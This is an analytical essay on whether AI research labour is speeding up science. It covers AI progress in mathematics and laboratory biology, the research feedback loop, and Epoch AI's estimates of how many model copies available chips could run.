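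People who grade a machine at their own jobs may be strict, and Epoch AI's work is mostly analysis of the AI industry, which is quite different from building models. The comparison over time is also rough. When the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job at Epoch AI the previous February, the models failed every task, but he used different tasks, and the later scores give credit for partial success. The finding still agrees closely with what Kirgis and colleagues found when they tested other models on other work. Neither finding contradicts OpenAI's claim, which is only that its intern can do well-defined tasks under direction.

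### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

This weakness matters less if AI can progress far through well-defined tasks alone. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the Kirgis team argue that agents could well speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but that this won't lead to explosive progress.

Cunningham and colleagues give a reason such work might produce only a short burst of progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing to zero, the run would still need half as much computing as before. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. On the other hand, an AI that is good only at narrow optimisation might find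 a way for models to learn from far less data, which would help with almost everything.

Their estimate that today's loop falls short of sustaining itself compares a threshold of 15 per cent more research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index with an actual gain of about 9 per cent. The 15 per cent comes from a condition that the product of three numbers must be greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so the ratio is 1.
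- **The response of ability to efficiency.** They put this at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **The gain in research effort from one more point.** Almost no data exist for this, but with the other two numbers at 1 and 6.5, it has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The 9 per cent is a cruder figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and staff at Anthropic estimated in 2026 that using Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, whereas 15 per cent a point would compound to more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point.

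A higher estimate of software progress could reverse the result. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 study of the first stage of training, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole process of making a model grows tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent. A gain of 9 per cent per point would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 4 per cent would not.

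Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. With so much uncertainty, their conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is only a reasonable best guess. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

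The companies could settle much of this by publishing what they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easier check, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, then millions of artificial ones would mostly be waiting for chips.

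## Mathematics and laboratory biology: two fields with different limits

Biologists have to wait for experiments on cells, animals and patients, while mathematicians seldom wait for anything except ideas and each other's comments. If cheap research labour speeds up science, the effect should therefore appear first in mathematics, and in 2026 it apparently did. The results from biology are fewer and harder to interpret.

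### 68 open problems and $300 for each

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems. Some turn out to need only a modest effort, while others have become central to whole branches of mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore built a test from 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought hardest and most interesting. A human solution to any of them would be worth publishing in a high-level journal.

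The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 to spend and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and that the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Its whole run cost about $20,000, because every failed attempt ran out of budget.

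Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different surrounding software, and it solved three more problems.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

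The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, which is probably less than a junior mathematician's annual salary. Most of the money went on failed attempts, including 172 at problems that Astra never solved. Repeating an attempt clearly helped with problems 1, 548 and 571. Astra tried most of the others only two to five times, too few to show whether a thousand copies would have solved more of them.

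Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. It includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from a single release by OpenAI. The problems were chosen for their difficulty, and these 17 were solved in about two months. Before that, by Bloom's rough estimate, AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre in total.

Astra's 3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to what AI could do in mathematics by the autumn. The test also requires more than a mathematician would. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite.

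### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. If each group covers about one problem, the model produced a publishable claim on roughly 9 per cent of the problems.

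The average result took computing equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. That is very little time for an open problem, but the average leaves out the failures. Epoch AI's figure for the cost of a single successful attempt leaves them out too. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how hard the 4,000 were.

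Most of the results have no formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, says about 42 per cent of the main results have one, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The figures may measure different things, or OpenAI may have added formal proofs after the release.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that relied on it. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more, repairing proofs in some and only correcting an outdated citation in one. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found so far. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and a few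 to contain errors that may be serious.

Outside mathematicians have been slow to confirm the ordinary written proofs. One manuscript proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem that connects geometry and algebra. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that the result had removed some technical complications from his own work, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Yet in late November nobody had finished checking the proof, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. A mathematician who builds on a theorem before its proof is fully checked takes a risk, as the two manuscripts that relied on the wrong sign show.

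The way the manuscripts are written makes them harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast starts from the point at which experts can't tell a model's papers from a scientist's. But these manuscripts suggest that a model may prove new theorems well before it can write like a mathematician, so models could begin to affect mathematics before one passes a full Turing test.

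### Whether checking is now the slow step

Checking a proof by machine has become much faster. Translating a human proof into Lean was once slow, tedious work for specialists. In September 2026 a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and in November Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours, as Quanta Magazine reports. The startup Axiom Math used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

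In at least one large case, the formal check took less time than the discovery. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by the company's account, the model spent 88 hours on the solution and 17 hours, about a sixth of the total, on formalizing and verifying it.

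That labour may have been expensive. Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?* reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to find the solution. OpenAI denied the allegations.

A successful Lean check guarantees only that the code proves the formal statement it contains. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Navier–Stokes code does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The paper may therefore contain an argument that no computer has checked.

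People also take far longer than machines to understand a new proof. By the time mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, they had spent seven weeks trying to follow the Navier–Stokes solution, about 11 times as long as the model took to find and verify it. When OpenAI claimed in October to have settled part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics, it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced before releasing it.

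The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude in about six weeks. He released about 17 million lines of Lean. The organization that develops Lean said the next day that it had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

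Nobody, including Alpöge, understands the whole argument yet. An ordinary written version would fill about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Reading 20 pages every working day, a person would need about 12 years to finish it. Alpöge suspects that most of it is unnecessary, so a much shorter proof may exist. AI could help to find and explain it.

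How much mathematics has sped up therefore depends on what mathematicians want from a proof. Thousands of theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and a verified proof of the hypothesis establishes all their conclusions at once, even if nobody has read it. But mathematicians also read proofs to find methods that work elsewhere. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the Financial Times that the role of mathematics has never been just to prove results, but also to build structures and understand them. On that view, progress is now limited by how fast people can read proofs, and more artificial mathematicians would mostly add to the backlog of unread proofs until they learnt to explain their work.

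### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for fast progress in biology in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines an AI more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, which can run as millions of copies and direct laboratory work. He predicts that once this AI exists, biology and medicine could make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times.

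His argument rests on a small number of discoveries that made many others possible, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He thinks more highly talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because many past ones came from small groups, often years after they had become possible. In 1987, biologists first saw the odd repeats in bacterial DNA that later gave CRISPR its name. They did not turn the system into a gene editor until 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in late 2023.

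Cheap research labour might have cut much of the first 25 years, when few people were studying the repeats and nobody saw what they could be used for. The next 11 years went largely to making the treatment safe and testing it in patients, and would have been harder to shorten.

Amodei himself lists several limits. Experiments on cells and animals can go only as fast as the biology allows, and many depend on the results of earlier ones. Some questions lack good data, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and people's habits slow things down, and the laws of physics can't be broken. He expects these limits to hold AI back severely at first, but thinks it will later find ways round many of them, for instance by designing better experiments. He also doubts that biology could fit a century of progress into a year. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, but his estimate is more cautious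 than the usual picture of an intelligence explosion.

The waiting times are easy to underestimate. A typical line of human cells doubles about once a day, so growing a thousand times as many takes ten days. The standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats lasts two years. In people, the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, found in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021) that drugs that reached the market took 10.5 years on average from the first trial to approval:

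- 2.3 years in phase 1, which mainly tests safety
- 3.6 years in phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works
- 3.3 years in phase 3, which tests it in many more patients
- 1.3 years with the regulator

A million artificial biologists could plan a million experiments at once, but running them all at once would require enough laboratories, and each flask of cells would still need ten days.

### Three projects with laboratory or clinical results

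Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, shows how AI and people can divide the work. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the system for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping certain cells in the retina clear away more debris, and proposed drugs to test. People ran the experiments on cultured cells, while Robin analysed the data and chose the next experiments. The best candidate was ripasudil, a drug already used in Japan for glaucoma.

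FutureHouse said the project took about two and a half months from idea to finished paper. It went quickly partly because the drug already existed and the tests needed only cells in a dish. Finding out whether ripasudil helps patients with this disease would require a clinical trial, which Robin can't do much to speed up.

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone further. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to block and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those on 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Each group had only 17 or 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety, so a larger trial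 needs to confirm the benefit.

Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, which it had by early 2021. AI did this part of the work, and it was fast by the industry's standards. The next stages took more than four years, up to the publication of trial results in June 2025, and the third phase of trials was still not complete.

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is closer to the kind of research labour considered here, because a general-purpose model did the search. The company had set up its own biology laboratory that spring. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A group of 950 agents searched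 for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the finding to Claude, with "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially the same as his own unpublished finding. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

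The dispute affects what the 21 hours measure. If anything from Mestre's sessions reached the agents, through training or otherwise, they may have recovered someone else's discovery. If nothing did, two independent searches found the same pattern, which makes it more credible but no longer new.

Whichever group was first, Anthropic has not found out what the system does, and its work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and pointed out that they don't demonstrate gene editing. The agents may have shortened the time it takes to find a curious pattern in a mass of data. With CRISPR, the next step took biologists 25 years. How quickly researchers working with Claude complete that step for this enzyme will be a better test of Amodei's claim.

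### A ten-year drug programme

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two of which are spent reading, choosing a target, designing molecules, planning trials and analysing results. If AI did all this thinking instantly, development would take eight years, making it 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, times as fast. An AI a thousand times cleverer would not speed it up further if the other eight years stayed the same.

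The obvious reply is that the other eight years would not stay the same. Better thinking also changes which experiments people run, and most drug trials end in failure. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization's report gives these success rates:

| Stage | Share that goes on to the next stage |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52 per cent |
| Phase 2 | 29 per cent |
| Phase 3 | 58 per cent |
| Regulator's decision | 91 per cent |

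Multiplied together, these success rates come to about 8 per cent, so companies have to start trials of nearly 13 drugs for each one that reaches the market. If a better choice of targets doubled the success rate in phase 2, the overall rate would be about 16 per cent and companies would need to start trials of only a little over six, though each successful drug would still take eight years.

There is some evidence that choosing drug targets better raises the success rate. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics supported the link between their target and the disease. AI's record is less clear. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 21 successes among 24 AI-discovered molecules that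 had completed phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, where most drugs fail, four out of ten succeeded, but the sample is too small to distinguish that rate from the usual 29 per cent. AI may have become good at designing safe molecules but not yet at finding effective ones.

More effective drugs can also have shorter trials. A drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients, because the number required falls with the square of the effect. Recruiting them takes less time, although each patient still has to stay in the trial long enough for the disease to change. Amodei points to the Covid-19 vaccines, which went from design to authorization in less than a year. Few medicines have all the advantages those vaccines had. They worked very well, the disease was infecting large numbers of people, and governments paid companies to carry out steps in parallel that they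 would normally have done one after another.

The number of new drugs a year could in theory rise tenfold. Removing the two years of thinking and halving the other eight would make each programme 2.5 times as fast. Doubling the success rate would bring the gain to five times, and running twice as many programmes at once would bring it to ten. Research labour could remove the thinking time and perhaps double the success rate. Halving the other eight years and running more programmes also depend on patients, hospitals, factories and regulators.

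Even then, only two four-year programmes fit one after the other into eight years. A century of ordinary medicine fits about ten ten-year programmes in a row, and researchers can use the patient results of each to plan the next. To match that, AI would have to get the same lessons from cells, animals or simulations, or from many trials run at the same time. Amodei's forecast seems more plausible for the tools of biology, such as gene editors and methods of measurement, than for cures that have to be tested in people for years.

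### The output and breadth of science as a whole

Studies of millions of papers give a wider view, though they measure publishing more than discovery. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, examined 2.1 million preprints and estimated which authors had started writing with a language model. Those authors then produced 24 to 89 per cent more papers, depending on their field and background, and cited a wider range of earlier work.

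More papers do not necessarily mean more science. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that the relationship reversed among papers written with language models. Reviewers have therefore lost a rough way to tell good work from bad while submissions are rising. An analysis described in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* also found that about one in 277 papers in the PubMed medical database from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

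The largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and AI of every kind, including older machine-learning tools for analysing data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier. Some of this gap must come from who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories would probably have published more anyway.

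In the same papers, the range of topics shrank by about 5 per cent where scientists used AI, and researchers engaged with each other's work 22 per cent less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. The narrowing is small, and most of these papers predate agents that can run a project by themselves, but it is a warning for the idea of a million artificial researchers. If copies of one model all tend to choose the same questions with plenty of data, a field could get far more papers on the topics it already understands best and few more on those where nobody has collected the data.

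## Epoch AI's counts of how many copies could run

Arguments about artificial researchers often assume a million copies or more, and Epoch AI has twice estimated how many copies the available chips could run. In October 2025 it concluded that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers. A year later it calculated that the chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million sessions of the best models at once. The two numbers measure different things, because a session is one running copy, while a digital worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day, counted only on tasks that AI can already do.

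### Seven million digital workers at OpenAI

The 2025 estimate starts from the number of tokens that OpenAI's models wrote in a day, which Epoch AI worked out in two ways.

One of Epoch AI's estimates starts from OpenAI's hardware. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which the equivalent of about 480,000 ran finished models. At their peak 8-bit speed, 480,000 H100s could do about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that they ran at 5 to 30 per cent of that peak and estimated that they did about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

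The other approach starts with ChatGPT's usage, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day. If the average message took 4,000 tokens, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Software built on OpenAI's models might add another 4 trillion, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also saw Google's figure of 35 trillion tokens a day as support for its estimate, but the figure is weak evidence because it very likely includes the text given to Google's models as well as the text they generate. If the models were given eight tokens for each one they generated, they generated only about 4 trillion a day.

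Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens make a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million digital workers, but only if a token from GPT-5 does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch AI therefore also looked at METR's software tasks, where GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on work that would take a person an hour.

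| Basis for a day's work | Tokens a day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million |

The METR figures are the better guide to research labour because they come from work that the model did. But they cover only software, and the exchange rate varies a lot between tasks. For example, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to.

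Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million digital workers, a factor of about 750. Even the low end is about 40 times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at the leading AI companies, not all of whom were researchers. The estimate therefore shows that OpenAI had the hardware for a very large artificial research staff, but it is far too imprecise to forecast how fast research would go.

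### Dividing by a brain

An older method divides the available computing power by the computing rate of a human brain, without using tokens. A supply of 10²⁵ FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that is enough for about 100,000 workers.

Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70. Even 70 somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the brain calculation assumes a brain that runs 24 hours a day, whereas a digital worker represents the output of an eight-hour day. The same computing would cover about 350,000 eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

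The gap is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain's computing rate. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating that rate. He thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. Estimates based on what neurons and their connections appear to do mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. He thought it unlikely, but possible, that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹.

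At 10¹³ FLOP per second per brain, OpenAI's chips would have been enough for nearly 12 million brains, more than Epoch AI's median. The number falls to about 1,200 at 10¹⁷ and about a tenth of one brain at 10²¹.

To estimate how many copies of an existing model such as GPT-5 can run, it makes more sense to measure the computing power the model uses than to start from estimates for the brain. GPT-5 works nothing like a brain, so even a narrower range of brain estimates wouldn't settle the number. Carlsmith's figures also concern the hardware that ideal software would need, and real software may need far more. The brain method is still of some use for a machine that nobody has built yet.

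### Why every running session takes up memory

Both methods count arithmetic, but memory often runs out first. To write its next token, a model needs the intermediate results it calculated for every earlier token in the conversation. Recalculating them each time would be very slow, so the chips keep them in fast memory, in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"). Sessions that share one set of weights generally need separate caches, because each contains different text.

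Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, and the weights take up 0.5 terabytes at half a byte each. A session with 8,000 tokens of context needs about 280 megabytes, so the rack has room for about 46,000 such sessions. An agent that has worked through many documents or a lot of code may have 128,000 tokens of context, which take up about 4.5 gigabytes. The rack has room for about 2,900 sessions of that size, or about 40 per chip.

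A full rack would also be slow, because the chips must read all the caches as well as the weights for every new token. At the rack's top memory speed, reading all 13.4 terabytes takes 23 milliseconds, which would limit each session to about 43 tokens a second. Epoch AI compared its model with real tests and found that systems reach only about 30 per cent of the theoretical memory speed. An operator who wants quick agents therefore has to run fewer of them. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes a related problem, in which full memory leaves both the processors and the links to memory underused.

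Context length has a huge effect on total output. Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, as of late 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. A count of artificial researchers that assumes short, chat-length requests could therefore be 40 times too high if research needs long ones.

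Long contexts are normal for agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from cached prompts, so the agents were mostly rereading text they had already seen. Rereading cached text takes far less computation than processing it from scratch, but the cache has to stay in memory. Because rereading adds to the count, a total of tokens "processed" can greatly overstate the amount of new work.

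### The 2026 estimate, based on memory

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based Epoch AI's second estimate on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. They chose it because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They used projected shipments of this memory between 2025 and 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the industry could produce, then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once.

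According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result for today's most capable models was 33 million to 171 million agents. An agent here is a session that runs all 168 hours of the week. A full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye count each agent as a little over four employees. The total is then equivalent to about 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

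Counting hours may overstate how much work agents can do, because an agent may get less done in an hour than a person. Epoch AI's 2025 median implied that a day's work takes 2.7 million tokens. A session that writes 30 tokens a second all day and night produces about 2.6 million, so by that standard it does the work of about one person. Agents that write faster, or need fewer tokens for each task, would do more.

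With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model, Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 58 times as many as with the best models. A model needs less memory for each session if it compresses its cache, and it reads less data for each token if it uses fewer of its weights at a time. Kimi K2.6, for example, stores a compressed cache. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic in one part of the model, but it is worthwhile when memory is the limit.

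Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, has a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve without becoming too slow. NVIDIA reports that each GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used a similar rate, their 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips, and each of those chips could serve only one to five agents running a frontier model. A copy of the best available model would use a large part of a very expensive chip, possibly all of it.

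For science, the choice between the two totals depends on which models are good enough researchers. If only the newest and largest are, the lower total applies at first, but perhaps not for long. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the hardware needed for each copy fell as quickly, the count would rise from 33 million or 171 million agents to 1.9 billion in one to one and a half years. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so the hardware requirement may fall more slowly.

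### Training clusters and AI 2027's million fast copies

Several earlier estimates assumed that the company could run the model on the chips that had trained it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, calculated that GPT-4's training cluster performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At about 10¹² FLOP per token, the cluster could write 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies that each wrote 10 tokens per second.

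Davidson expected the number of copies to rise tenfold with each generation of GPT. If developers keep weights and training text in the best proportion, a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much text, and so a hundred times as much computing to train. Training it in the same time requires a cluster a hundred times as powerful. That cluster can run ten times as many copies, because each token takes only ten times as much computing to generate.

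This rule gives 3 million copies of GPT-5, which is not far from Epoch AI's 7 million. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-5 probably needs less computing per token than Davidson assumed for GPT-4, while his copies write only about a third as many tokens a day as Epoch AI's median implies for a digital worker.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested in 2024 that there might be 100 million human-equivalents. He assumed that better algorithms would keep the cost of a token roughly constant even as models improved, so the number of copies could grow as fast as the supply of chips.

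The training cluster may not be the right basis for counting copies. A company with a machine that could do any remote job would have good reason to rent more chips, and could pay for them with what the copies earned. But its rivals would want the same chips, and a government that considered the machine a matter of national security might restrict where it could run.

Dean (2025) made a more detailed prediction in *Compute Forecast*, written for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In that scenario, the leading company runs about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. The copies use only 6 per cent of the company's computing power, and their experiments use another 35 per cent. This partly addresses the worry that running artificial researchers would leave too few chips for experiments.

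This forecast's hardware numbers look reasonable so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and The Decoder reported an estimate of more than 15 million in January 2026. He expected 100 million by the end of 2027. If the stock grew 2.6 times a year from 15 million, it would reach about 101 million by then.

The number of copies is also in line with Epoch AI's later estimate. Dean puts the leading company's share of the world's AI computing at about a fifth, and 6 per cent of that is 1.2 per cent of the world total. That share of the chips in Li and Bye's calculation would run between 400,000 and 2 million frontier agents.

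The speed is much harder to match. Five hundred words a second is about 670 tokens a second, while the fastest setting in the benchmark that NVIDIA reports requires 300. Dean relies on specialised chips and large efficiency gains, and he warns that this part of the forecast depends far more on the rest of the scenario than the hardware part does.

### How quickly copies could multiply

A company that finishes training a capable machine could have many copies running almost immediately by loading it onto chips that were running an older model. The first jump in numbers could therefore be very large, limited only by how many chips the company is willing to take from other work. After that, the number of copies grows only as fast as the company can get more chips or reduce the computing power each copy needs.

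Epoch AI has measured the growth of hardware in several ways, and the rates are quite different.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Time to grow tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Peak 8-bit speed of all chips sold to date, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 2.4 years |
| Total computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 1.9 years |
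| Memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips | 4.0 to 4.5 times | 1.5 to 1.7 years |
| Capacity to run agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 1.5 years |

The 2.5 comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and the 3.3 from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Epoch AI calculated the growth in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, by multiplying chip shipments by each chip's specifications. The last row and the 2.6 for peak speed over the same year come from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. An individual company's computing power can grow faster than the industry's; OpenAI's grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI.

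The last row is the most relevant to how many copies could run. It uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in its cache. Capacity by this measure grew faster than peak speed because the newest chips have much more memory, faster memory and better links to each other. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of the world's peak speed in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the findings.

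Epoch AI calculates the index from the chips' specifications, and real services may do worse. When it checked the index with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. NVIDIA's own results show a GB300 running 41 times as many DeepSeek agents as an older H200, whereas the index gives a factor of eight. Part of that difference could be that the model is large and barely fits on the older chips. NVIDIA also has an interest in showing its new chips at their best.

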